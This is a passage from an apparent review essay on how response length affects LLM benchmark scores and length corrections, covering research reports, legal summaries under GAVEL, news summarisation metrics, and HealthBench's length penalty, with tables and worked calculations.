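Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues argue that their 3,000-word cap makes the benchmark a test of prioritization as well as knowledge. They chose that limit because real staff briefs are about that long, and a commander does need the most important points in limited space. But an average scenario has 110 positive criteria, which leaves about 27 words for each, including headings and citations. No human planner wrote a brief for comparison, so nobody knows what share of the criteria a good staff would meet in 3,000 words.

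By contrast, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRBench Pro* that requiring research reports to have a common length also tests compression and selection, which changes what the benchmark measures. Their main ranking therefore sets no length limit. Each question has about 300 criteria, and a report meets each one by covering a particular relation between two topics, so a longer report can score much higher.

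Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by rerunning seven models on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words. They did not cut reports that went over the target. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Words, no target | Score, no target | Words, with target | Score, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,252 | 49.1 | 1,198 | 43.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,622 | 45.2 | 1,496 | 44.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 45.1 | 1,350 | 41.9 |
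| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,448 | 43.2 | 1,225 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,308 | 36.9 | 1,239 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 878 | 35.8 | 1,163 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 32.1 | 1,035 | 34.0 |

The results resemble those from MA-Bench. The rankings with and without the word target have a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between length and score falls from 0.96 to 0.71 with the target. The gap between the best and worst models again shrinks by about a third, from 17 points to 11. Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote almost the same amount with the target, yet Qwen scored 5 points higher, a difference that length can't explain.

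GLM-5.2 took first place from Qwen3.8-Max by 1 point, but the lead is doubtful because GLM exceeded the word target by 25% while Qwen kept to it. MA-Bench would have cut the extra words. Cutting answers at the limit stops a model from gaining by ignoring the instruction, but it can remove whole sections.

Researchers can avoid both problems by letting models write freely and comparing only reports of similar length. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of ten research agents, did this as a check. Claude ranked first, and it stayed first after a regression adjustment for length. But in comparisons between reports of similar length, Claude won only 52% of the time, while GLM won 60%. So the method of controlling for length can change which system looks best, even on the same reports.

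### The choice of limit

MA-Bench tested only one limit, and the order might change at another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models on mathematics and science questions at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4% correct, compared with 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score of the four, 94.9%.

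These limits cover a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so they also restrict how much it can work out. A model got no credit if it reached the limit before finishing, and this rule caused some of the changes in order. On competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models had finished. A planning brief can still earn points for its first 3,000 words, so MA-Bench is probably less sensitive to the exact limit.

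### When larger models do better by writing less

Nearly every model in MA-Bench scored lower with a word limit, but a limit can raise scores on questions with short answers. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of these problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters (a measure of model size) beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

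Hakim then gave those 115 problems to seven of the models and asked for brief answers, such as a solution to a mathematics problem in under 50 words. The larger models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The smaller models' accuracy fell by about 3 points from 84.4%. Hakim concludes that larger models make mistakes by elaborating too much.

The title overstates the result, because the smaller models still led by 14.8 points overall. The order reversed on two of the five datasets:

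| Dataset | Smaller models' lead, standard prompt | Smaller models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Part of the improvement may be unrelated to length. Hakim chose these problems because larger models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt could turn some failures into successes. The study did not include a prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity, which would have tested this.

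The brief prompts also changed the format of the answer. On the multiple-choice datasets, they asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, which the standard prompt did not. A program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find the letter, so some of the larger models' failures may have been correct answers in a form that the program missed. The BoolQ result fits this explanation, because the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No" and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap. Hakim instead explains that result by saying that reading questions need more elaboration. The mathematics result is harder to attribute to format, since neither prompt specified how to present the final number.

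Even if writing more does lead larger models into errors on these problems, the finding carries over poorly to professional work. A mathematics problem has one answer, and any text after it can only do harm, whereas a planning brief or clinical recommendation must cover dozens of things, and the most common fault is omitting some of them. The models in Hakim's study are also mostly from 2023 and 2024. The finding most likely to carry over is that length instructions affect some models much more than others, so a benchmark's prompt can change its ranking.

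## In summarisation, does the extra text carry content an expert would include?

When an expert has summarized the same documents, graders can check whether a model's extra text contains what the expert chose to include. In GAVEL, the benchmark of civil rights lawsuits, the extra text mostly does not match the expert's summary. The two models that wrote the most outside the benchmark's checklist matched more of the expert's own additions than the other models did, but most of what they added was not in the expert's summary. Writing more also did not lead to a higher rank among the leading models, where the model that wrote the least came first and the one that wrote the most came last. However, most models leave out much of what experts include, especially when the court file is long.

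### Word overlap rises with length

Researchers faced this problem long before models wrote legal summaries. ROUGE, the standard measure for news summaries, is an older score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its recall version never falls when a system adds text.

Until about 2015, researchers avoided the problem by fixing the length. The DUC summarization contests asked every system for the same number of words or bytes, which served the same purpose as a word cap in MA-Bench. Recall was then a fair measure, because no system could gain by writing more. This practice ended with neural summarizers, whose output length depended on their training. Researchers switched from recall to F1, expecting long summaries to score lower because they would lose precision.

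Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, tested that expectation on news articles. They had four systems write summaries of different lengths, starting at 50 words and reaching 300 for three of the systems. Recall kept rising with length, even for a system that picked sentences at random. F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words and then slowly declined. But the sixteen systems they compared wrote only 43 to 85 words on average, and in that range F1 still rewarded length. Measures that compare meaning instead of words also rose with length up to about 100 words, then leveled off.

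### Comparison with a random summary of the same length

Dividing a score by the number of words would be wrong, because F1 does not rise in a straight line. Sun and colleagues instead divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random summaries of the same average length:

normalized score = system's F1 ÷ random system's F1 at that length.

A score of 1.40 means the system scored 40% higher than random selection. For example, summaries from a neural system called Pointer-Generator averaged 62 words and had an F1 of 0.392. Random summaries of that length scored 0.280, so the system's normalized score is 0.392 ÷ 0.280 = 1.40. The table shows seven of the sixteen systems.

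| System | Mean words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalized score | Rank by F1 | Rank by normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up (neural) | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 | 1 | 2 |
| Neural sentence selection | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 | 5 | 5 |
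| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 | 12 | 15 |
| Neural sentence selection, then compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 13= | 3 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 | 15 | 13 |

Lengthening random summaries from 43 to 85 words raised their F1 by 0.051, about half the gap between the best and worst of the sixteen systems. Copying the first three sentences of the article outscored many neural systems, but it also produced the longest summaries, and correcting for length drops it from fourth to eleventh. Compressing the selected sentences to about half their length seemed to make one system much worse, but the compressed version ranks third after the correction. The bottom-up system stays near the top with or without the correction, so its lead does not come from length.

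Normalization slightly overcorrects for length. The rank correlation between length and score is 0.50 before normalization, and recalculating it from the normalized scores gives about −0.2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short summary can more easily beat a random summary of the same length by a large margin than a long one can. The method would also be awkward for legal work, because sentences drawn at random from dozens of court documents would rarely match an expert's summary. The random summary's score would then be close to zero, and dividing by it would give unstable results.

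Human ratings had the same problem. When crowd workers rated summaries from six systems, the systems' average informativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with summary length. Sun and colleagues then varied only the length, using sentences from the start of each article. Informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7 when the limit increased from 50 to 110 words. The longer summaries told readers more, but the system was no better at choosing what to include.

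### How GAVEL grades a legal summary

GAVEL compares individual facts to separate choosing what to include from writing more. Dou and colleagues took 100 lawsuits from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, where legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary. The cases form five groups of twenty, with court files of about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Twelve models summarized every case, using a prompt that defined the 26 checklist items on which most of the score depended.

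A judge model lists what the tested model's summary and the expert's summary each contain for every checklist item, along with the supporting text. Many items have several values. A case may have three plaintiffs and five court rulings, and a summary that names two of the rulings gets partial credit. The judge then matches the two lists, and the checklist F1 is calculated from all the values together, so items with many values count for more.

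The next step covers residual content, which is any passage that does not state or support a checklist value. The judge splits this content into single facts, such as "The case is closed", and matches them with the residual facts in the expert's summary. Residual facts appear in 78% of the expert summaries, with an average of 6.8.

Two different quantities describe this material:

- The **residual share** is the proportion of a summary's text that no checklist item covers. It measures how much a writer adds beyond the checklist, whether or not the additions are any good.
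- The **residual-fact F1** measures how well a model's residual facts match the expert's. A model can have a large residual share and an F1 of zero.

The judge also rates how closely the model's writing style resembles the expert's, on five aspects such as formatting and the order of events. The overall score combines the three parts:

overall score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist F1 + r × residual-fact F1] + 0.1 × style.

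Here r is the residual share of the *expert's* summary, which averages about 0.11. The model's residual share does not enter the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a checklist F1 of 59.1, a residual-fact F1 of 7.3 and a style score of 71.0. With the average r, the part in brackets is 0.89 × 59.1 + 0.11 × 7.3 = 53.4, and the overall score is 0.9 × 53.4 + 0.1 × 71.0 = 55.2. The published score is slightly higher, at 55.4, probably because r varies from case to case.

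Residual facts therefore carry only about a tenth of the weight, so GAVEL measures material outside the checklist but does little to discourage it. GPT-4.1's residual-fact F1 is 10 points higher than Gemini's, which is worth about 1 point overall. If Gemini added so much irrelevant material that its residual-fact F1 fell to zero, it would lose only 0.7 points, apart from any effect on style.

### Summary length and rank

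The table lists the models in order of overall score. Precision and recall are for the checklist.

| Model | Mean words | Precision | Recall | Residual-fact F1 | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 476 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 71.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 559 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 9.4 | 69.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 695 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 586 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
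| GPT-4.1 | 712 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 17.3 | 68.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | 943 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 391 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 65.5 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 371 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 6.3 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 324 | 66.1 | 43.4 | 4.8 | 66.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 293 | 69.3 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 264 | 65.9 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 270 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 3.5 | 59.9 | 42.9 |

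Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between output length and overall score is 0.76. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the six proprietary models and the six open models, which are weaker and write less. The correlation is about −0.9 among the proprietary models and 0.94 among the open models.

The open models may rank in order of length because they leave so much out. Their recall is between 38% and 49%, so a longer summary could still add many important facts. The proprietary models write more, and extra length adds less to their summaries. GPT-4.1 wrote 50% more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but covered 6 percentage points less of the experts' checklist.

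Dou and colleagues also correlated the length and score of individual summaries. The rank correlation was 0.36 for all models, −0.13 for proprietary models and 0.20 for open ones. As with the research reports, mixing easy and hard cases may hide some of the benefit of length, because proprietary models other than GPT-5 tended to write more on the longer court files, where scores were lower.

The models in second to sixth place are also too close to tell apart, because they lie within 1.3 points of one another. GPT-5 comes sixth partly because of its style score. Dou and colleagues found that it often wrote sections and lists when instructed to write a narrative. Without the style component, it would be fourth, 0.1 points behind Claude Sonnet 4. Style is also the least reliable part of the score. On style, the best of five judge models agreed with human raters only slightly more often than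 chance (kappa of 0.157, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is more secure, since it leads by 2 points and stays first whenever content makes up at least a quarter of the score.

### The expert's length matters too

GPT-5 wrote close to 1,000 words about almost every case, whereas the experts wrote much more about big cases than small ones. The next table compares GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in each group of cases.

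| Court file in tokens | Expert's words | GPT-5's words | GPT-5's score | Gemini's words | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 470 | 960 | 50.4 | 405 | 61.8 |
| 64,000 | 745 | 968 | 53.8 | 426 | 55.6 |
| 128,000 | 745 | 986 | 51.4 | 475 | 56.7 |
| 256,000 | 1,126 | 963 | 51.5 | 515 | 51.0 |
| 512,000 | 1,339 | 840 | 53.0 | 560 | 51.9 |

GPT-5 ranks last of the twelve models on the shortest files. It ranks first on the two longest groups, although Dou and colleagues describe it as weaker at every length. Its leads on the long files are small, and each group has only twenty cases, but the swing of more than 12 points between the two models is hard to attribute to chance.

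The evidence on extra text is clearest for the shortest files, where GPT-5 wrote more than twice as many words as Gemini (555 more) but covered slightly less of the experts' checklist content (62.6% compared with 63.6%). The extra words lowered GPT-5's precision to 46.8%, compared with 63.4% for Gemini.

On the longest files, GPT-5's precision rose to 63.1%. It may have chosen its facts better there, but the experts also wrote nearly three times as much as on the shortest files, so any fact was more likely to appear in their text. A score based on matching an expert therefore favors models that usually write about as much as the expert. That is reasonable if the expert's length suits the reader. Under such a score, one model can look verbose on one set of cases and thorough on another without changing how it writes.

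### Omission on long cases

On the longest files, every model wrote far less than the experts, who averaged 1,339 words. The proprietary models averaged 536 to 840 words and the open ones 244 to 379. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6% on the shortest files to 47.9% on the longest, while its precision rose slightly. Over all the cases, precision was 10 to 29 points higher than recall for ten of the twelve models, the exceptions being GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

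Most of these summaries are too short, so a length penalty would be the wrong correction. But more words alone would not fix them. The five highest-scoring models had average matching scores of over 0.6 out of 1 for basic facts such as the filing date, but below 0.2 for settlements and related cases. Information about settlements and related cases is rare and usually appears near the end of the documents.

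Some models never received the part of the file that described the settlement. The two Claude models could accept 200,000 tokens at a time and most of the open models about 130,000. Dou and colleagues made longer files fit by cutting the end off each document. A summary may therefore omit the settlement because of the model's input limit rather than a tendency to write briefly.

To find out how many of the missing facts models could recover, Dou and colleagues had them read each file in 16,000-token pieces and update a list of checklist values as they went. Recall was 28 points higher than the average for the five leading models' summaries, and 46 points higher for related cases. But the lists also included many values that the experts had left out, and the best version had a checklist F1 of only 38.8 against human annotations. The models were better at collecting facts that might matter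 than at choosing which ones belonged in a summary.

### What GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 added

Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had a larger share of their text outside the checklist than the experts did. Multiplying each average share by the average length gives a rough estimate of how much text this was.

| Writer | Mean words | Residual share | Approximate residual words | Residual-fact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
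| Experts | 885 | 11.1% | 98 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 712 | 18.4% | 131 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 | 943 | 18.6% | 175 | 16.7 |

The two models also have the highest residual-fact F1, so some of their extra text is what an expert would include. But the scores are low. If a model states ten residual facts and the expert states seven, an F1 of 17% means that one or two of the model's facts match the expert's and the other eight or nine are not in the expert's summary.

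A higher F1 also doesn't prove that these models select better extra facts. Over 90% of the summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 contained more than eight residual facts, while the other models averaged fewer than four. If a summary by one of those other models contains three residual facts and has an F1 of 7%, it matches about 0.35 of the expert's seven facts, so each of its facts has roughly a 12% chance of matching. For the model with ten facts and an F1 of 17%, the chance is about 14%. Most of the difference in F1 could therefore come from the number of facts included. At an F1 of 7%, adding any fact with a better than 3.5% chance of matching raises the expected score.

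The measurement is also rough. Before grading, Dou and colleagues tested how well judge models could identify which words of a summary belonged to a checklist item. GPT-OSS 20B, the best open model at this, agreed with human annotators on 83.7% of words. It was therefore wrong on about one word in six, while the shares being compared are 11% and 18%. The comparison may still hold if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every writer, but not if, for example, it misses checklist items more often in GPT-5's lists than in an expert's prose. The judges' lists of residual facts also matched a human annotator's only moderately well, with an F1 of 0.70 at best.

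### True facts that the expert left out

One of GAVEL's cases shows how a true and useful fact can count as an error. It concerns a Palestinian woman whom US immigration authorities detained in Texas. The expert's summary is 496 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 498 and GPT-5's is 944. The expert's summary ends at July 1, 2025, when the district judge had not yet ruled on whether to release her. Both models also report that on July 16 the judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge to consider new issues. A lawyer would want to know that, but it counts as excess in the scoring because the expert's out-of-date summary doesn't include it.

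GPT-5's summary also contains text that few readers would miss if it were cut. It ends by stating that there has been no trial, appeal, settlement or monitoring arrangement, which closely follows the checklist in the prompt. A precision score counts these statements the same way as the July ruling, so it doesn't distinguish an update from an empty remark.

GPT-4.1's residual-fact F1 of 17.3% is hard to interpret because two experts would not write the same summary. GAVEL has only one expert summary per case, so nobody knows what a second expert would score. GPT-4.1's result would be poor if a second expert scored 80%, but nearly as good as a person's if that expert scored 25%.

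An example from news suggests that experts can differ a lot. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, compared two models' summaries of an article about rare gibbons in China with three summaries written by people. One person emphasized deforestation and population growth, and another emphasized the historical documents that revealed the decline. These are the ROUGE-1 scores of the same two model summaries against each person's version:

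| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model summary A | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.400 |
| Model summary B | 0.452 | 0.247 | 0.541 |

Summary B's score more than doubles, and the winner changes, depending on whose version serves as the reference. Word overlap exaggerates the disagreement because people can state the same fact in different words. But the reference versions also included different facts, which can skew a residual measure that uses a single reference.

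### Facts that several models agree on

SCURank scores summaries using agreement among models rather than relying on one expert. Wang and colleagues had nine models summarize the same article, split every summary into single facts, and grouped the facts that meant the same thing. A fact earns one point each time it appears across the summaries, and a summary's raw score is the total points of the facts it contains.

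A longer summary contains more facts and so tends to score higher. Wang and colleagues tried dividing the total score by the number of tokens, or by the square root of that number. In an invented example, a 60-token summary scores 40 points and a 100-token summary scores 55. Dividing by length gives 0.67 and 0.55, so the shorter summary ranks higher. Dividing by the square root of length gives 5.2 and 5.5, so the longer one does.

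They chose between these options by measuring how closely the scores followed word count, using Kendall's rank correlation on two collections of news articles.

| Collection | No correction | Divided by length | Divided by square root of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| XSum | 0.21 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Dividing scores by summary length overcorrects in both collections, as a flat penalty per character can on long answers. Dividing by the square root of length brings the association between score and length closest to zero, and Wang and colleagues adopted that method. But zero is the right target only if longer summaries are no better than shorter ones.

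Agreement among models is also a weak substitute for an expert's judgment. In legal work, the facts most models mention are the easy ones, such as the filing date. A settlement term that only one model found would earn a single point, though it might be what the reader most needed.

### Longer news summaries with more names

Another news benchmark fits the length explanation better. In *VoxSumm*, Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026) gave three models synthesized recordings of BBC articles and had them write a one-sentence summary in another language. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, Qwen3-Omni second and Gemma 4 12B third, both in similarity to the BBC's own summaries and in ratings by bilingual people. Gemini and Qwen consistently wrote longer summaries than the BBC's, while Gemma usually wrote shorter ones.

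Jeon and colleagues then counted the people, places and organizations named in the English summaries. With two of the three kinds of prompt, the higher-ranked models named more of them than the BBC summaries did, so their extra length was not empty wording. But the count does not show whether those names belonged in a summary. If the BBC's editors are the standard, the models included names that an expert had chosen to leave out.

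The third kind of prompt gave the models five example summaries to imitate. Gemini then named only about as many people, places and organizations as the BBC did, and its similarity score was its highest, at 0.727 compared with about 0.69 for the other prompts. That counts against a simple rule that more is better, though the examples may have helped in other ways too. The match between rank and length could easily be a coincidence, since there were only three models and they differ greatly in size. Jeon and colleagues call it only a possible association.

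### Separate scores for completeness and conciseness

A single score hides whether a model lost points by leaving things out or by putting too much in. Some researchers therefore report the two separately. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, use these definitions:

- completeness = key facts that the summary covers ÷ all key facts in the document
- conciseness = summary sentences that contain a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary.

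If a document has ten key facts and a five-sentence summary covers six of them in four of its sentences, completeness is 60% and conciseness is 80%. Conciseness here is the share of sentences that contain a key fact, so it falls when whole sentences are filler but not when a sentence is wordy. A long, heavily padded sentence with one key fact counts as fully concise.

Liu and colleagues argue that completeness and conciseness trade off strongly. From a collection of 13,348 summaries, they kept those with at least one score above a threshold, excluding those where both scores were perfect or both were zero. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the rank correlation between the two scores fell from −0.04 to −0.85. Much of that fall comes from the selection. When at least one score must be above 0.9 and perfect summaries are excluded, the most complete summaries will tend to be less concise,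 and vice versa. The correlation of −0.04 in the least selective sample suggests that the two scores are nearly unrelated.

Comparisons between models show even less sign of a trade-off. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had people check summaries of news, government reports, medical papers, meetings, interviews and booking conversations. The table gives the six large language models' percentages on the English documents and their ranks among all eight systems tested.

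| Model | Completeness | Rank | Conciseness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 1 | 81.9 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7 | 2 | 80.1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.9 | 3 | 84.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 4 | 78.0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.2 | 5 | 81.3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 6 | 73.7 | 7 |

Completeness and conciseness have a rank correlation of 0.6 across these six models. If the models differed only in how much they wrote, the most complete would be the least concise. Gemini 1.5 Pro covers more than GPT-4o and has fewer sentences without a key fact, which it could not achieve just by adding text. Both columns are needed to compare GPT-4o with Llama, because GPT-4o covers 11 points more but Llama writes fewer sentences without a key fact.

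Min and colleagues took the key facts from the source documents, so a useful fact does not count as an error just because one expert left it out. But GPT-4o drafted the list of facts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B voted on which to keep. All three were also among the models being evaluated, and a list made by models may favor what models tend to mention.

The same separation changes the order of the leading models on GAVEL. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 have the highest checklist recall of the twelve models, but GPT-5 has the lowest precision. A lawyer who mainly fears missing a ruling and will check the court file anyway might prefer either of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who will read only the summary has more reason to choose Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose recall is within 4 points of theirs and whose summaries are shorter.

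## When does a length correction remove real capability, and can it be gamed?

A length correction removes real capability when the extra text contains things the user needs. It can also rank the weaker of two models first if the better one loses less than most models by writing briefly. Developers can also optimize for the corrected score. In 2026, the makers of a medical system raised its corrected score by cutting its text by more than a third, which probably removed some content that earned credit.

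### The case for correcting

A model can easily write a longer answer, but people need time to read it. On MedArena, the comparison site for clinicians, a typical pair of answers totaled about 8,000 characters, or some 1,300 words. Reading that much takes about five minutes, but clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, so they must have skimmed or skipped much of the text. Giving points for a fact near the end of a long answer may therefore reward something a busy doctor never sees.

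Length can also change the result when ability stays the same. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), LightRAG, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, answered the same questions twice, and a judge model compared the two sets. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a difference of 25 tokens could produce a gap in win rates of over 50%, even when the core content was similar. Both sets came from the same system, so ability can't explain the gap, although the longer answers may have contained an extra fact or two.

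Wordiness can even be a sign of weakness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models' wordy answers were often less accurate than their concise ones, and wordiness was associated with signs of uncertainty.

Without a length correction, a company that keeps its model's answers short for its users' benefit loses rank to one that doesn't. This gives every developer a reason to make answers longer, so supporters can argue that even an imperfect correction is better than none.

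### The case against correcting

An omission is harder for a reader to fix than an unnecessary paragraph, which they can skip. If an answer leaves out an interaction between two of a patient's drugs, the doctor may never learn of it. Omission is also the most common fault in planning briefs and legal summaries. Under a rubric, extra text earns points only if the judge finds something in it that an expert asked for. Experts also write more when there is more to say, as GAVEL's legal experts did about the largest court files.

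Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) argue in *MDIA* that a flat penalty per character also applies to references, caveats and patient-specific warnings. A doctor may need these to check the advice or to follow it safely.

However, a more informative answer can still be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested judge models on pairs of answers about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When that share rose to 50%, they did only slightly better than random guessing. The judges apparently gave credit for information even when it was wrong.

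The dispute is partly about whether a score should measure an answer's value to the user or what a model can do in a fixed amount of space. If the goal is to measure value to the user, useful text should earn points at any length, minus some allowance for reading time. A length correction should remove the points for extra text, even useful text, if the goal is to measure what a model can do in a fixed space.

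### Three causal diagrams

Whether a length correction removes the right points depends on whether longer answers score higher because of padding, coverage or ability. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes".

knowledge → score ← length

Here the judge gives points for the knowledge an answer contains and separate points for its length. Subtracting the points for length leaves the points for knowledge, so the correction works as intended.

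knowledge → length → score

In this case, a model with more knowledge scores higher because it has more to write. If it knows about a drug interaction, it adds a sentence about it, and that sentence earns points. Subtracting the effect of length removes the credit for knowing about the interaction.

length ← ability → score

If greater ability leads a model both to write longer answers and to score higher, but length itself does not raise the score, there is no length effect to correct. A comparison of different models will still show that longer answers score higher.

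The effect of a correction also depends on how researchers estimate the slope, the number of points that extra length appears to earn.

| Role of length | Slope across different models | Slope when one model writes more | What the correction removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cause | Positive | Positive | Undeserved points |
| Route for knowledge | Positive | Positive | Points for content |
| By-product of ability | Positive | Zero | Points for ability, if the slope comes from comparing models |

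OpenAI's slopes come from the same models writing at different lengths, so the third diagram can't explain them, but either of the first two could.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define the distinction formally for reward models, which score answers during training. They call length spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once the question and the answer's other measured features are known. They point out that several causes can act through length at once, and that human preference data can't fully settle which features are spurious.

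### How the better model can lose

Suppose a medical rubric has twenty criteria worth 5 points each. Model A writes 4,000 characters and meets fourteen criteria. Model B writes 2,000 characters and meets twelve. The two that only A meets are lowering the dose for the patient's kidney disease and warning about a drug interaction, and the patient needs both.

Researchers set the length penalty by asking a third model, C, for answers of 2,000 and 4,000 characters. C's longer answers score 12 points more, all for correct and useful content. The penalty is therefore 3 points per 500 characters over 2,000, or 12 points for model A.

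| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Score when asked for 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The correction puts B first, although A is better when both models write freely and when both write 2,000 characters. A prioritizes well, so it loses only one criterion when it has to write less. The correction assumes that A would lose as much as C does. Any penalty above 2.5 points per 500 characters would put B ahead.

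### What a linear penalty assumes

Model A loses because the researchers applied one model's slope to another. Slopes also differ between real models, by a factor of almost two on one set of tasks in Med Evidence Bench.

A correction can also work on average but fail on individual questions. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve to a reward model's scores by answer length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same instruction, the four strongest of the five reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics, all five still tended to give longer answers higher scores after the correction,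 and for the same four this tendency was stronger than before.

A linear penalty also assumes that later text adds as much to the score as earlier text. In MA-Bench it added far less, so a constant penalty per unit of length can lower the scores of very long answers too much.

Factual errors could be a reason for penalizing later text more heavily, but the evidence is mixed on whether errors become more frequent as an answer gets longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more errors in the later parts of an answer and another that found a lower share of accurate facts in longer outputs. A fourth found that longer descriptions did not lead to more invented content.

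OpenAI's length penalty reflects how many points extra text tends to earn on each test, not how long the text takes to read. The penalty for 500 characters is about twenty times as large on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus, although 500 characters take equally long to read on both. The penalty can therefore discourage developers from making answers longer just to score higher, but it doesn't show whether readers wanted the extra text.

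OpenAI's method also assumes that asking for a longer answer changes only the length. If researchers lengthened answers with filler alone, the slope would probably be much smaller, because filler meets no criteria and several judge models from 2026 marked padded answers down in head-to-head comparisons. With a slope near zero, the correction would almost disappear. OpenAI's slopes are therefore probably due mostly to added content, though users may not need all of it.

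The last assumption is about short answers. OpenAI's formula adds points to any answer under 2,000 characters, whether it is concise or incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI compared a new ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Hard.

| Model | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,794 | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,450 | 27.1 | 31.4 |

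Sol is better on both scores, but 2.7 points of its 8.5-point adjusted gain come from shorter answers. Both models' answers already averaged fewer than 2,000 characters, and the scores don't show that cutting 344 characters helped users.

If OpenAI applied the formula literally, an empty reply would score 15.7 on this test, far more than the 3.8 scored by the medical model trained with points for each criterion. No developer would submit empty replies, but the formula also gives a smaller bonus to any other answer that is too short.

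### MDIA and the shorter answers

Other researchers have started to report OpenAI's length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a suite of medical tests, reports it for HealthBench Professional. When customers compare systems by this score, developers have a reason to shorten their models' answers.

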